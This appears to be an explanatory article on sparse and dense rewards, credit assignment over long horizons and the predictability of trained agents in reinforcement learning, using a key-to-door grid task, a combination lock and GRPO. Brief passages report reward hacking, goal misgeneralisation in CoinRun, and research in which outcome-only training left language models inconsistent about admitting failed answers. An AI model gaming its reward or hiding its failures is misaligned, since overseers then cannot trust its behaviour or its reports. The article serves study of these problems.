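# Sparse and dense rewards, credit assignment over long horizons, and how predictable trained behaviour is

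## Rewards, returns and the credit assignment problem

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error from a numerical score, called the reward. The agent acts in an environment such as a game, a simulated room or a computer with software tools. The environment changes in response, and the agent receives a reward. Training then makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. The designers score the results but don't have to show the agent the right actions. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) lists applications including board games, climate control, car driving and the steering of stratospheric balloons.

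Designers have to decide when the agent receives reward. A sparse reward is zero at almost every step. The extreme case is a terminal reward, which the agent receives only when the attempt ends, such as one point for winning a game. A dense reward is informative at many or all steps, such as a running score for a walking robot's forward speed. The choice affects how quickly the agent learns and how much designers can predict about what it will do between the start and end of a long task.

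### The key task and the basic terms

A robot stands beside a locked door in one corner of a room of 5 by 5 squares. The key is in the opposite corner. At each step the robot can move one square in any of four directions, pick up the key or drop it. Moving into a wall or trying to pick up a key that isn't there uses a step but changes nothing else. The attempt ends with a reward of 1 if the robot brings the key back to the door, or 0 if 20 steps pass first. The quickest solution takes 17 steps (8 moves, a pick-up, 8 moves), so the robot can waste three steps and still succeed. This is the key task, a small variant of the "key-to-door" puzzles that researchers use to test learning methods.

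The state at step t, written sₜ, is everything about the present situation that bears on what can happen next. In the key task that means the robot's square, the whereabouts of the key and the number of steps used so far. The action aₜ is what the agent does in that state, here one of six options. The policy is the agent's rule of behaviour:

π(a | s) = the probability that the agent takes action a in state s.

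Training changes the policy and leaves the room as it is. An episode is one complete attempt, and the record of it is a trajectory:

s₀, a₀, r₀, s₁, a₁, r₁, s₂, …

where rₜ is the reward that follows action aₜ. The horizon T is the number of steps over which rewards count towards the objective, at most 20 in the key task. The return is the sum of the rewards from some step to the end:

Gₜ = rₜ + γ rₜ₊₁ + γ² rₜ₊₂ + … (up to the horizon).

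The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, is part of the objective and sets how much a reward shrinks for each step of delay. With γ = 1, a 17-step solution and a 20-step solution both have a return of 1, so the robot gains nothing by finishing sooner. With γ = 0.99 their returns from the start are about 0.85 and 0.83, and with γ = 0.9 they are about 0.19 and 0.14, so the quicker solution is better in both cases. In tasks without a fixed end, the discount factor acts as a soft horizon. A reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ). When γ is 0.99, this total is 100, and rewards several hundred steps away count for very little.

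The agent's objective is the policy with the highest expected return from the start. Three further quantities describe how well a given policy is doing along the way. The state value is the average return from a state onwards if the agent follows its policy:

v(s) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s].

The action value is the same average when the agent first takes a particular action and follows its policy afterwards:

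q(s, a) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s, aₜ = a].

The advantage is how much better an action is than the policy's average in the same state:

A(s, a) = q(s, a) − v(s).

An example with invented figures shows how these fit together. Suppose γ = 1 and a half-trained robot has just reached the key's square after 8 moves. Half the time it picks up the key, and it then gets back to the door in time in 60 per cent of runs. The other half of the time it steps away, and it comes back for the key and succeeds in only 20 per cent of runs. Then q is 0.6 for picking up the key and 0.2 for stepping away, v is 0.4, and the advantages are +0.2 and −0.2. Many training methods raise or lower the probability of an action in proportion to its advantage, so what the robot learns depends on how well it estimates these numbers. With a single reward at the end, its estimates can be very poor for a long time.

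### Sparse, delayed and misspecified

Pignatelli and colleagues object to treating sparse and delayed rewards as one thing, as writers on the subject often do. A reward is sparse when few steps carry any information about how the agent is doing, and delayed when it arrives long after the action that earned it. A combination lock that opens at once on one code in ten thousand has a sparse reward with no delay. Heating a large building has a delayed reward that isn't sparse, because every turn of a valve changes the temperature, but an hour later.

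For sparsity Pignatelli and colleagues give a formal measure. A problem is ε-information-sparse if

max over π of E[ D( P(G | s, a) ‖ P(G | s) ) ] ≤ ε,

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. In words: even under the most informative policy, learning which action the agent took hardly changes the forecast of its return. They found no agreed test of the same kind for delay, though they do separate two causes of it. Sometimes an early action pays off only if the right actions follow, as when the robot picks up the key and must still carry it back. In other problems nothing after the early action matters, and the learner has to disregard a long run of irrelevant steps before the reward turns up. The latter case is awkward for methods that give the most credit to the most recent actions (eligibility traces are the classic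 example), because the recent actions had nothing to do with the result.

A reward is misspecified when it differs from what the designers want, regardless of its timing. A chess program that earns points for every captured piece has a dense and prompt reward, but it may learn to capture pieces and lose games. The key task's reward is sparse and delayed, but it is correctly specified if the designers only want the robot back at the door with the key within 20 steps. If they also want it to keep off a wet patch of floor, the same reward is misspecified. An agent is reward hacking when it collects a misspecified reward through behaviour the designers did not want.

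Pignatelli and colleagues cite a theorem by Bowling and colleagues which suggests that goals can usually be expressed as a reward. Under mild conditions, for a coherent ranking of policies from better to worse, some reward function exists whose maximisation agrees with the ranking. Designers still have to find that function and write it down, and most of the practical trouble with misspecified rewards arises at that step.

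### Minsky's question

In 1961, Marvin Minsky described the credit assignment problem, which is how a learning machine should divide the credit for a success among the decisions that led to it. In chess, for example, a vast number of decisions go into a game that ends in a win or a loss.

Minsky considered the simplest answer, giving each of a million decisions a millionth of the credit. He thought this would work only where the decisions are more or less independent, and that machines that assigned credit this way could solve only easy problems. He cited a machine by Friedberg that generated random programs of 64 instructions and, after each success, made each instruction in the successful program more likely to appear again. On extremely simple problems, it took roughly a thousand times longer than pure chance would have. Minsky argued that an instruction is useful only together with its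 neighbours, so rewarding instructions individually was unlikely to achieve much. He wanted designers to define success locally, for each sub-goal, and to train machines on gradually harder problems.

Pignatelli and colleagues restate the problem as estimating, from limited experience, how much an action influenced an outcome. Formally, they look for a function K(context, action, goal) whose value is that influence. The advantage is one such function, with the state as its context and the return as its goal. There are many others, and they do not think the field has settled which of them should be called credit. Measures of causal influence are more robust than action values to changes in the environment, but they are harder to learn from observation alone.

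One of their examples shows why credit is more than a list of good actions. An agent makes a series of two-way choices, and the first choice alone decides whether it gets the reward. After a correct first choice, every later action belongs to some optimal policy, even though none of them affects the reward. An agent can therefore learn to get the reward without learning which of its actions caused it.

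Minsky's million decisions no longer look like an exaggeration. Developers now train large language models, programs that generate text in small pieces called tokens, to work as agents that browse the web or repair software. According to Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, training episodes for these agents typically last from 10 to more than 100 turns, often contain 100,000 to 500,000 tokens, and end with a single reward for success or failure. One reported set-up for software repair averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. Simple methods still give every token in the episode the same advantage. If an episode fails after one bad tool call at turn 3 and dozens of sensible ones, all the calls receive the same penalty. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from the same problem, that a sparse reward for the outcome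 does not show which decisions deserve credit.

### Finding a reward in the first place

Credit assignment requires a reward to assign credit for, and finding one is a separate problem called exploration. An untrained robot that picks among its six actions at random will nearly always use up its 20 steps without earning the reward. Every such failure has a return of 0, so a run in which the robot carried the key most of the way back scores the same as one in which it never left the door.

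Pignatelli and colleagues use a key-to-door puzzle to distinguish exploration from credit assignment. Exploration has to produce the first success, by luck if necessary, and further successes from time to time. Once there has been a success, credit assignment is the process of working out which actions mattered. A robot that found the 17 steps by luck will probably not repeat them, whereas one that took the same steps because it had learned the value of the key will.

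This suggests a way to diagnose a failing agent. If its stored experience already contains enough successes and it still does not improve, the fault lies with credit assignment. The survey calls the number of successes needed an open question and proposes comparing methods by the minimum share they require. It also cites evidence that finding successes and learning from them are separate problems. Several standard algorithms learn poorly from a few isolated successes but improve considerably when training replays those successes more often, even though replay adds no new experience.

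### Whether the agent succeeds, and how

Predictability is how well designers can say, before running a trained agent, what it will do between start and end. Designers who can watch a thousand test runs in the same room may need no theory, but without those runs they have to predict the agent's behaviour from the reward, the training method and their experience with similar agents.

In the key task with γ = 1, the value of the starting state, v(s₀), is exactly the probability that the robot gets back with the key in time. A designer with a good estimate of v(s₀) can forecast how likely the robot is to succeed, but not which route it will take. A robot might succeed in 99 runs out of 100 and cross the room differently almost every time. The behaviour of a badly trained robot that always pushes against the same wall for 20 steps is perfectly predictable, even though it never succeeds.

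Some parts of an agent's behaviour are also easier to predict than others. A designer can tell from the rules of the task that every successful run must include a trip to the far corner and a pick-up, but the individual moves are harder to predict. Pignatelli and colleagues use the word breadth for the number of different histories that lead to the same outcome. They note that great breadth is often no obstacle to good performance, because it makes good behaviour easier to find. However, it also makes the agent harder to predict, since every further good route is another thing the agent might do.

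### Changing the reward and changing the credit

Suppose the robot learns too slowly. Its designers could add a reward of 0.5 for picking up the key, or they could leave the reward alone and improve the robot's estimate of how much picking up the key contributed to the final reward of 1. Both changes strengthen the same action, and they might look alike in a progress report.

The added reward changes how behaviours rank. Suppose one robot always fetches the key but never brings it back, while another completes the task in 30 per cent of runs and otherwise stands still. Under the original reward, with γ = 1, their expected returns are 0 and 0.3. With the bonus they are 0.5 and 0.45, so the robot that never completes the task has the higher return. Designers can build bonuses that leave the best policies unchanged, but this takes a special construction.

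A change in how training computes credit need not touch the objective at all. The plainest case is the step from action values to advantages. A common training rule changes the policy, on average, in the direction

E[ q(s, a) ∇ log π(a | s) ],

where ∇ stands for the gradient, the direction of change in the agent's parameters. Subtracting v(s) from q(s, a) turns the action value into the advantage. It also removes from the average a term equal to v(s) times the gradient of the sum of π(a | s) over all actions. That sum is always 1, so its gradient is zero and the average direction of learning stays the same. What usually falls is the noise around it, and the agent needs fewer episodes.

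Zhang's survey of recent work on language models draws a similar distinction. Of its 69 papers, 56 present methods that redistribute a signal derived from the outcome, and the other 13 contribute related techniques, such as reward shaping or better exploration. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* fits the first group. It takes the outcome reward as given and blends credit for the whole episode with credit for the single step, in proportions that vary from decision to decision.

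In practice, the method of credit assignment can affect what the agent learns even when the objective stays the same. Estimates of credit can be biased, training stops before it reaches the best policy, and when several policies are equally good, the method may influence which one the agent learns. Even so, designers who change only the credit assignment can keep reasoning about the same objective, whereas those who add a reward have to work out again which behaviour scores best.

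## What a reward given only at the end leaves undetermined

When an agent receives reward only at the last step, every earlier term in the return is zero. For an episode of N steps, what remains is

G₀ = γᴺ⁻¹ × (final reward).

When reward is given only at the end, two episodes with the same final reward and the same length have the same return, whatever happened earlier. If the discount factor γ is 1, episodes with the same final reward have the same return even if their lengths differ.

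### 4,900 equally good solutions

A shortest route to the key has four moves in each of two directions, in any order, so there are 8!/(4! × 4!) = 70 such routes. The way back has another 70, so the key task has 70 × 70 = 4,900 quickest solutions. Discounting rules out the slower solutions of 18 to 20 steps, and so would a small penalty for every step, but neither favours any of the 4,900 over the others.

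A vase placed on the centre square would break if the robot drove over it. There are 6 ways to reach the centre in four moves and 6 ways to go on from there, so 36 of the 70 routes on each leg cross it and 34 do not. All 4,900 solutions receive the same reward, but only 34 × 34 = 1,156 of them, about 24 per cent, leave the vase intact.

The 24 per cent is a share of solutions, not a forecast of what a robot will do. A robot that picks evenly among the 4,900 solutions spares the vase in 24 per cent of runs, but one that tosses a coin at each square to choose between the two useful moves spares it in 39 per cent, because it crosses the centre with probability 6/16 on each leg. A robot that keeps to the walls always spares it, and one that zigzags down the diagonal never does. All four are optimal, so a designer who knows the reward, and knows that the robot maximises it perfectly, still cannot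 predict whether the vase will survive.

A reward given only at the end can still depend on the vase's condition, since designers could set it to 1 only if the key is at the door and the vase is whole. But a final check misses anything that leaves no trace by the end of the episode, and anything that nobody thought to include in it.

### Which changes to the reward leave the best policies alone

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly when two rewards have the same optimal policies. Their setting is an environment with finitely many states and a discount factor below 1. A new reward R₂ keeps the optimal policies of an old reward R₁ if and only if there is a number Ψ(s) for every state such that

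E[ R₂(s, a, s′) + γ Ψ(s′) ] ≤ Ψ(s) for every state s and action a,

where s′ is the next state, and the two sides are equal for exactly those actions that were optimal under R₁. Ψ(s) is then the best value the agent can achieve from s under the new reward. The old best actions reach it and all other actions fall short.

In the key task with γ = 0.99, designers could penalise the robot for pushing against a wall while it still has time to succeed. Such a push was already worse than the best move, so this penalty passes the test and leaves the best policies unchanged. A penalty for breaking the vase, however small, fails the test because moves onto the centre square used to be optimal and no longer are. It reduces the number of best solutions from 4,900 to 1,156.

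The theorem determines which policies are optimal, but not which of them a training run will produce. It also applies only to agents that reach an optimum. Skalse and colleagues point out that practical algorithms often don't, and that it may be prudent to preserve the ranking of all policies, not just the set of best ones. A penalty for pushing against walls may well change what a half-trained robot does, even though it doesn't affect a perfectly trained one.

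The theorem also limits what an observer can infer from behaviour. Even someone who knows every optimal action in every state can recover the reward only up to the changes described above, a limit that Skalse and colleagues call partial identifiability. Someone who only watches one robot go round the vase every time knows less, and cannot tell whether the reward included a penalty or the robot settled on that route by accident.

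The ambiguity grows when designers infer a reward from data in one environment and use it in another. A robot never slips on a dry floor, so data collected there don't constrain the reward for slipping, but that reward matters on a wet floor. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that rewards which no such data could distinguish can differ by any amount wherever the new environment responds differently to an action. Their proof relies on rewards that can depend on the state following the action.

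### What breaks the ties

Training ends with a particular policy, so something other than the reward must select among the policies that earn equal reward. Luck in exploration may be one factor. Training first raises the probability of the route on which the robot first succeeds, so the robot takes that route more often and collects more reward there.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, derive this feedback for a simplified agent that picks its final outcome directly. If outcomes i and j have probabilities pᵢ and pⱼ and advantages aᵢ and aⱼ, then under idealised training

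d/dt log(pᵢ / pⱼ) = pᵢ aᵢ − pⱼ aⱼ.

Two tied outcomes have the same advantage a, so the right-hand side becomes a(pᵢ − pⱼ), and the more likely outcome becomes even more likely relative to the other. The same applies to a robot that picks a whole route at once. Suppose it succeeds by one route in 2 per cent of runs, by another in 1 per cent, and fails in the rest. Then a = 0.97, and the first route starts to become more likely relative to the second, although both earn the same reward.

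Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse onto a few outcomes is inevitable and exponentially fast. For exact ties, their formula supports a weaker claim, because *a* shrinks towards zero as the agent approaches success on every attempt, which slows the drift. They did observe collapse in a small grid world with four equally rewarded regions. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training method that compares each attempt with others in its group, put most of the probability on a single region, even with a bonus for random behaviour. When they divided each reward by the frequency of its outcome, the agent covered all four. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar result in very small text models trained with a pass-or-fail reward. From eight random starting points, nearly all outputs became valid, but they lost almost all their variety.

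Many developers of language models add a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, and this breaks ties in a more orderly way. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) includes a proof that if the starting model gives every action some probability, the penalised problem has a single best policy, which does the same. In a room without chance events, that policy gives a trajectory τ the probability

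π*(τ) ∝ π₀(τ) exp( G(τ) / β ),

where π₀ is the starting policy and β the strength of the penalty. Trajectories with equal returns keep the relative odds they had at the start. With γ = 1, a robot that spared the vase in nine out of ten of its successful runs before training would do so in nine out of ten afterwards. Designers could then forecast its treatment of the vase from its old habits, provided that training gets close to this optimum.

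Experiments with random rewards also suggest that the starting model affects the result. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained two checkpoints of the language model OLMo-2 on the same stored answers with the same random rewards and got different results. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) adds the choice of prompts as a factor. It hypothesizes that even random rewards mostly reinforce correct answers when training uses a narrow set of questions that the model already tends to answer correctly.

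### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known case where a tie in reward mattered comes from CoinRun, a simple video game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced. The character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. The coin is the only reward, and a level ends when the character collects it, dies or reaches 1,000 steps.

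In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 such levels for 200 million steps, with a reward of 10 for reaching the coin. Going to the coin and going to the right-hand end earned the same return in every training level. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents still dodged obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This is called goal misgeneralisation, which means that an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but pursues something other than what its reward was for. It differs from misspecification because the reward was correct.

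The success rate alone would not have revealed the problem. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent got the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, which could look like partial success. But a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent, and the small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at staying alive. Langosco and colleagues also tested whether their agents were heading for the wall behind the usual coin position or simply moving right. When they made the wall permeable, agents went straight through it in all 114 cases where they reached it. The part of the agent that estimates state values had learned something different again, and gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall.

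In these experiments, agents trained with different random seeds (the starting numbers for a program's random choices) consistently learned the same one of the goals that fit the reward equally well. Langosco and colleagues suggest that networks tend to learn whichever stand-in for the goal is simpler or gives more frequent feedback. Such tendencies are hard to guess in advance. In a maze experiment, the researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 cases, following colour over shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, however, found that shape generally mattered more than colour in their own mazes.

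Brown and Young trained 108 agents to seek one object, or two different objects in succession, and tested them in 276 settings that each offered a pair of objects. The reward did not determine the agents' choices between them, but the choices were fairly consistent. The researchers gave each object a score for each agent, and these scores predicted the more frequent choice in about 90 per cent of held-out pairs. Preferences from the first stage of training often persisted after the second. A model with 57 fitted parameters, shared across a larger set of 298 agents, predicted preferences from the training history alone, and a version fitted only to agents with one stage of training also predicted the preferences of agents with two. These results are encouraging for predictability, but the predictions required data from many similar agents, and the study used one kind of network and one seed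 per agent.

Designers can also vary the goal's location during training. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the failure. In another replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over the rightmost 20 per cent of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. The maze agents needed much more variation before they stopped relying on location. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) instead changes the training objective to minimise the largest gap, on any level, between the agent's return and the best possible return. In theory this rules out the failure, and approximate versions were more robust in grid worlds.

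CoinRun is weaker evidence against sparse rewards in particular. A dense reward for getting closer to the coin would also have failed to distinguish going to the coin from going to the end of the level, because the coin was always there in training. To separate the two, the designers needed training levels with the coin somewhere else.

### Training the same system twice

If training always produced the same one of the equally scoring systems, designers could observe one system's habits and rely on them in the next. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, showed why this can fail. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many different models that score equally well on the usual test. They trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. On the standard test,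 accuracy was 75.9 per cent with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated images the standard deviation was 2.4 points, and the standard score hardly predicted which classifiers would do well. On brightened images it was only 0.3 points, so how much training leaves undetermined depends on what is tested.

Those classifiers learned from labelled examples. The closest follow-up for reinforcement learning with a reward only for the outcome is *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (Feng, Goodman and colleagues, 2026). They used GRPO to train a language model of 1.5 billion parameters, which already tended to admit its failures, on arithmetic puzzles. The reward depended on solving the puzzle and had no term for honesty about failure. Across 20 runs of the same procedure, the share of puzzles solved stayed between 0.34 and 0.49, while the share of failures that the model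 admitted ranged from 0.26 to 0.90. Ten runs ended above the starting model's rate of admission and ten below. A reward that strongly encouraged or discouraged admissions would have moved most runs in the same direction.

When Feng and colleagues changed only how the computer split up its batches, which alters rounding but not the mathematics, the rate of admission varied from 0.19 to 0.85 across six set-ups. Repeating one set-up exactly gave identical results five times out of five, so the process was deterministic, but nobody could have forecast its result without running it. The researchers also restarted training ten times from the same halfway point with different random sampling, and the final rate ranged from 0.11 to 0.88. That was the widest spread in eight such tests, and the typical spread was much smaller.

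A control experiment supports the idea that the behaviour varied because training did not determine it. Feng and colleagues taught the model to begin some answers with "Thanks for the question", with no rule for when. After training, the phrase appeared in between 0 and 90 per cent of answers, depending on the run. When a marker in the prompt determined whether the model should use the phrase, 19 of 20 runs still followed the rule perfectly at the end of training.

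Credit assignment also had some effect. A model admits failure within a failed attempt, so a method that gives every token the same credit penalises the admission along with the mistake. Shielding the admission's tokens from that penalty raised the rate of admission by 0.19 on average in three pairs of runs, but larger follow-ups did not show that it reliably narrowed the spread between runs. A penalty for drifting from the starting model on failed attempts did narrow the spread. With that penalty, the small models solved fewer puzzles and models of 7 billion parameters solved slightly more.

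It is unclear how far this carries over to larger systems. Admissions still varied widely in models of 7 and 32 billion parameters, but so did the share of problems solved, so the contrast is less clear. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that larger language models with different seeds became more alike again late in training, while small ones never did. However, they compared text predictions, not habits that reinforcement learning leaves undetermined. In *Why2Speak* (2026), with three seeds for each of two rewards, a measure of behavioural dependence differed more between runs than between the rewards. Six runs are too few to be conclusive, but they give reason to distrust conclusions about a reward from a single run.

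### When the route doesn't matter

One objection is that designers who want only the key at the door have no reason to care which of the 4,900 solutions they get. Skalse and colleagues likewise argue that ambiguity about the reward does no harm if every reward that fits the evidence leads to the same result in use. Sinha and colleagues go further and treat a variety of equally good answers as valuable in itself, for example when chemists want many candidate molecules. A reward that leaves the method open also allows methods the designers would never have suggested, such as AlphaGo's Move 37 in Go.

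The objection is sound where its premise holds. It nearly holds in board games, where moves usually have no consequences beyond the result. In CoinRun it held during training but failed once the coin moved. In the arithmetic puzzles it failed from the start for anyone who relies on a model to report its own failures, or who trusts a correct answer that rests on faulty reasoning. The vase case is harder to guard against because the designers have to anticipate it.

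Once the designers have thought of the vase, they can sometimes protect it without slowing the robot. A small penalty for breaking it rules out 3,744 of the 4,900 best solutions, and the remaining 1,156 are just as quick. But if there were several vases and the shortest safe route took ten moves each way, the round trip would take 21 steps including the pick-up. That is one step over the limit, so the robot could not spare every vase and still succeed.

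## Why a single final reward is hard to learn from

A reward that comes only at the end gives an agent little help in finding any solution, let alone the one its designers would prefer. The difficulty is easy to measure with a combination lock that has four buttons and opens only if the agent presses the correct button 20 times in a row. The agent gets a reward of 1 if the lock opens and 0 otherwise, with no feedback along the way on whether each press was correct.

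### The first success

A lock with four buttons and a 20-press code has 4²⁰ possible codes, so an agent that presses buttons at random opens it about once in 1.1 trillion episodes. At a thousand episodes a second, its first success would take about 35 years on average. The failures are almost no help, because an episode with 19 correct presses gets the same reward of 0 as an episode with none.

If the designers instead rewarded each correct press as it happened, the agent could press one button throughout the first episode, another throughout the second and another throughout the third. It would then know the whole code and could open the lock on its fourth attempt. A longer code would still take four episodes, while each extra press makes random search take four times as long.

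The key task is easier because it has thousands of solutions and three steps to spare, but a robot that picks uniformly at random from its six actions still succeeds only about once in 40 million episodes. Language models start with an advantage because their training on text already makes sensible actions likely. If a model solves a problem in 1 per cent of attempts, it takes about 100 attempts on average to succeed once.

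### Noise from the other steps

After a few successes, the agent still has to learn which actions to repeat. A basic policy gradient method estimates the direction of improvement from one episode as

G₀ × Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ).

The same return multiplies the term for every action. This is correct on average, but in any one episode the return also reflects everything else the agent did.

A simple game shows how much this matters. The agent makes T separate choices, each of which adds 1 to its score if right and subtracts 1 if wrong, and it sees only the total G. An untrained agent gets each choice right half the time. If xₜ is the score from step t, the estimate of that step's credit is, up to a constant,

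xₜ G = 1 + xₜ × (sum of the scores from all other steps).

The 1 is the signal. In a game of T steps, the rest is noise with a mean of zero and a variance of T − 1. The agent has to average over 4(T − 1) episodes to reduce the typical error to half the signal. That is 76 episodes for a game of 20 steps and 3,996 for a game of 1,000. If the agent saw the score for each step, one episode would be enough.

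Subtracting the average return doesn't help here, because the average is already zero. When rewards arrive along the way, a learner judging an action can also ignore the rewards that came before it, since the action can't have caused them. A single final reward comes after every action, so the learner can't ignore it for any of them. Pignatelli and colleagues describe the same trend in realistic tasks, where each action affects a smaller part of the outcome as the environment grows more complex.

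### At most one bit per episode

A pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit of information, as much as the toss of a fair coin. If the agent succeeds with probability p, the average information in the result is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

A reward that only marks success or failure gives an average of 1 bit of information per episode when the chance of success is one half, and 0.08 bits when it is 1 per cent. For a random attempt at the lock, it gives about 4 × 10⁻¹¹ bits. The code contains 40 bits, two for each press, so at that rate the agent again needs about a trillion episodes. Separate rewards for each press would supply about 16 bits in the first episode. The software-repair agents described earlier get at most one bit from their reward for an episode of about 131,000 tokens.

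However, the limit applies only to the reward, and agents observe other things too. Suppose the lock had a lamp that went out at the first wrong press. The agent could then try a different button at the step where the lamp last went out, and it would open the lock in at most 61 episodes, still with a single reward at the end. Similarly, the robot in the key task can see when it has the key.

A single "good" or "bad" label per episode can be enough to learn from if the agent knows something about how the label depends on its behaviour. Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2021), in *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, assumed that a formula with unknown parameters generates the label. Under that assumption, they found an efficient algorithm whose average shortfall per episode shrinks towards zero.

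### How GRPO uses a group of attempts

GRPO, the training method that compares each attempt with others in its group, reduces the noise by having the model try the same problem several times. In its usual form, attempt i with reward Rᵢ gets the advantage

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − group average) / (group standard deviation).

Suppose one of the eight attempts in a group succeeds. The average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so every step of the successful attempt gets an advantage of about +2.65 and every step of the seven failures gets about −0.38. If seven attempts succeed and one fails, every step of the successes gets about +0.38 and every step of the failure gets about −2.65.

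If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average, so all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the group. The same happens if all eight succeed. When the model solves a problem in 1 per cent of attempts, about 92 per cent of groups contain only failures. At a success rate of 50 per cent, fewer than 1 per cent of groups are all failures or all successes. GRPO therefore needs problems that the model solves only some of the time.

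GRPO, like some other simple methods, gives every step of an attempt the same credit, so any wasted moves in the successful attempt also get +2.65. Zhang calls this a crude approximation that still works for shorter episodes. DeepSeek used GRPO with right-or-wrong rewards to train R1, a reasoning model whose answers to hard competition problems average about 23,000 tokens.

This noise also makes the trained agent harder to predict. Suppose half of all attempts include a detour that has no effect on success. In a group with one success, the advantages of the attempts with the detour add up to about +1.3 on average if the successful attempt took it, and −1.3 if it didn't. These totals cancel out over many groups, but when successes are rare, the first few can make the detour a habit, much as a robot's first successful route can become one.

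### Whether feedback on every step is necessary

In process supervision, the learner sees a reward for each step, while in outcome supervision it sees only the total. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) argue in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that process supervision has a smaller statistical advantage than the arguments above suggest. They consider offline learning, in which an older policy has already collected the episodes.

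Their method looks for a reward function over single steps whose sums match the recorded totals as closely as possible. It then fills in the missing step rewards and passes the data to any ordinary offline algorithm. Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, had already used this kind of least-squares fit for agents that gather their own data. With n episodes, Jia and colleagues prove that the fitted rewards give a policy's expected return with an error of at most about

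√( T³ C log(M/δ) / n ),

where the total reward lies between 0 and 1, M is the number of candidate reward functions and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. C measures coverage. It is the largest ratio, over all steps, states and actions, between how often the new policy takes an action in a state and how often the old policy did.

Rewards fitted to episode totals could be too high at one step and too low at a later one, so that the errors cancel in the old data but not under the new policy. Jia and colleagues show that this can't happen on a large scale in states that appear often in the data. Different episodes reach such a state by different routes and leave it in different ways, and what happens afterwards depends only on the state. Errors before the state therefore can't reliably offset errors after it, so if the totals fit well, the errors on each side can't vary much.

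Jia and colleagues conclude that outcome supervision is no harder statistically than process supervision, up to polynomial factors in the horizon, and that any gap seen in practice probably comes from the algorithms. But a polynomial factor can still be large. Ren and Xie (2026) found in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* that a learner given only each episode's total reward needs on the order of T⁴ episodes in the worst case, compared with a known lower bound of order T³ for a learner given every step's reward. Their hard case resembles the game of right and wrong choices above, with two actions per step, no chance events and good coverage. They attribute the extra factor of T entirely to the information lost when the rewards are summed into one number. For a task of 64 turns, that factor could mean 64 times as many episodes.

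The 2026 preprint *The Deterministic Horizon* gives a smaller estimate for a related problem, training a verifier to judge chains of reasoning. It predicts that labelling each step reduces the number of examples needed by a factor of about 6.7 for 20-step chains and 21.7 for 100-step chains. The measured factor on a set of mathematics problems was 4.8.

### Whether long horizons are hard in themselves

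In 2018, Jiang and Agarwal conjectured that the number of episodes an agent needs must grow at least polynomially with the horizon, even if the total reward always lies between 0 and 1. Wang, Du and colleagues (2020) disproved this for problems with a finite number of states and actions in *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?*. Their algorithm needs a number of episodes that grows only with a power of the logarithm of the horizon, and this result covers problems where the whole reward comes at the last step. The algorithm saves episodes by reusing stored transitions to simulate new policies, and it runs new episodes in the real environment only when the simulation would too often run out of data.

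The bound instead grows roughly with the fifth power of the number of states and the fourth power of the number of actions. The key task has about 650 combinations of robot square and key position, and six actions, so the bound is on the order of 10¹⁷ episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. Random play would succeed long before that. The theorem is therefore useful for understanding how difficulty grows with the horizon, but not for estimating how many episodes a particular task needs.

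The lock also shows why the number of states matters. With the lamp, the agent only has to track how many presses it has got right, which takes about 20 states. Without the lamp, it has to distinguish every sequence of presses, and there are about 370 billion of those before the final press.

### Where the assumptions fail

The result of Jia and colleagues depends on coverage of single states and actions, which is a much weaker requirement than coverage of whole trajectories. In data from random presses at the lock, each right press appears a quarter of the time, but the complete code appears once in 1.1 trillion episodes. If the state is just the number of presses so far, C is only 4, but the theorem doesn't apply. It requires the reward to be a sum of step rewards, and here one wrong press cancels the value of all the others. If the state records every press, the reward can be such a sum,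 but C rises to 1.1 trillion.

Ren and Xie prove that this is a real obstacle for tasks in which every step must succeed. Even with two actions per step, no randomness and C no greater than 2, any offline learner may need on the order of 2ᵀ episodes. Writing a proof is such a task if any wrong line makes it fail, but many practical tasks let the agent correct its mistakes.

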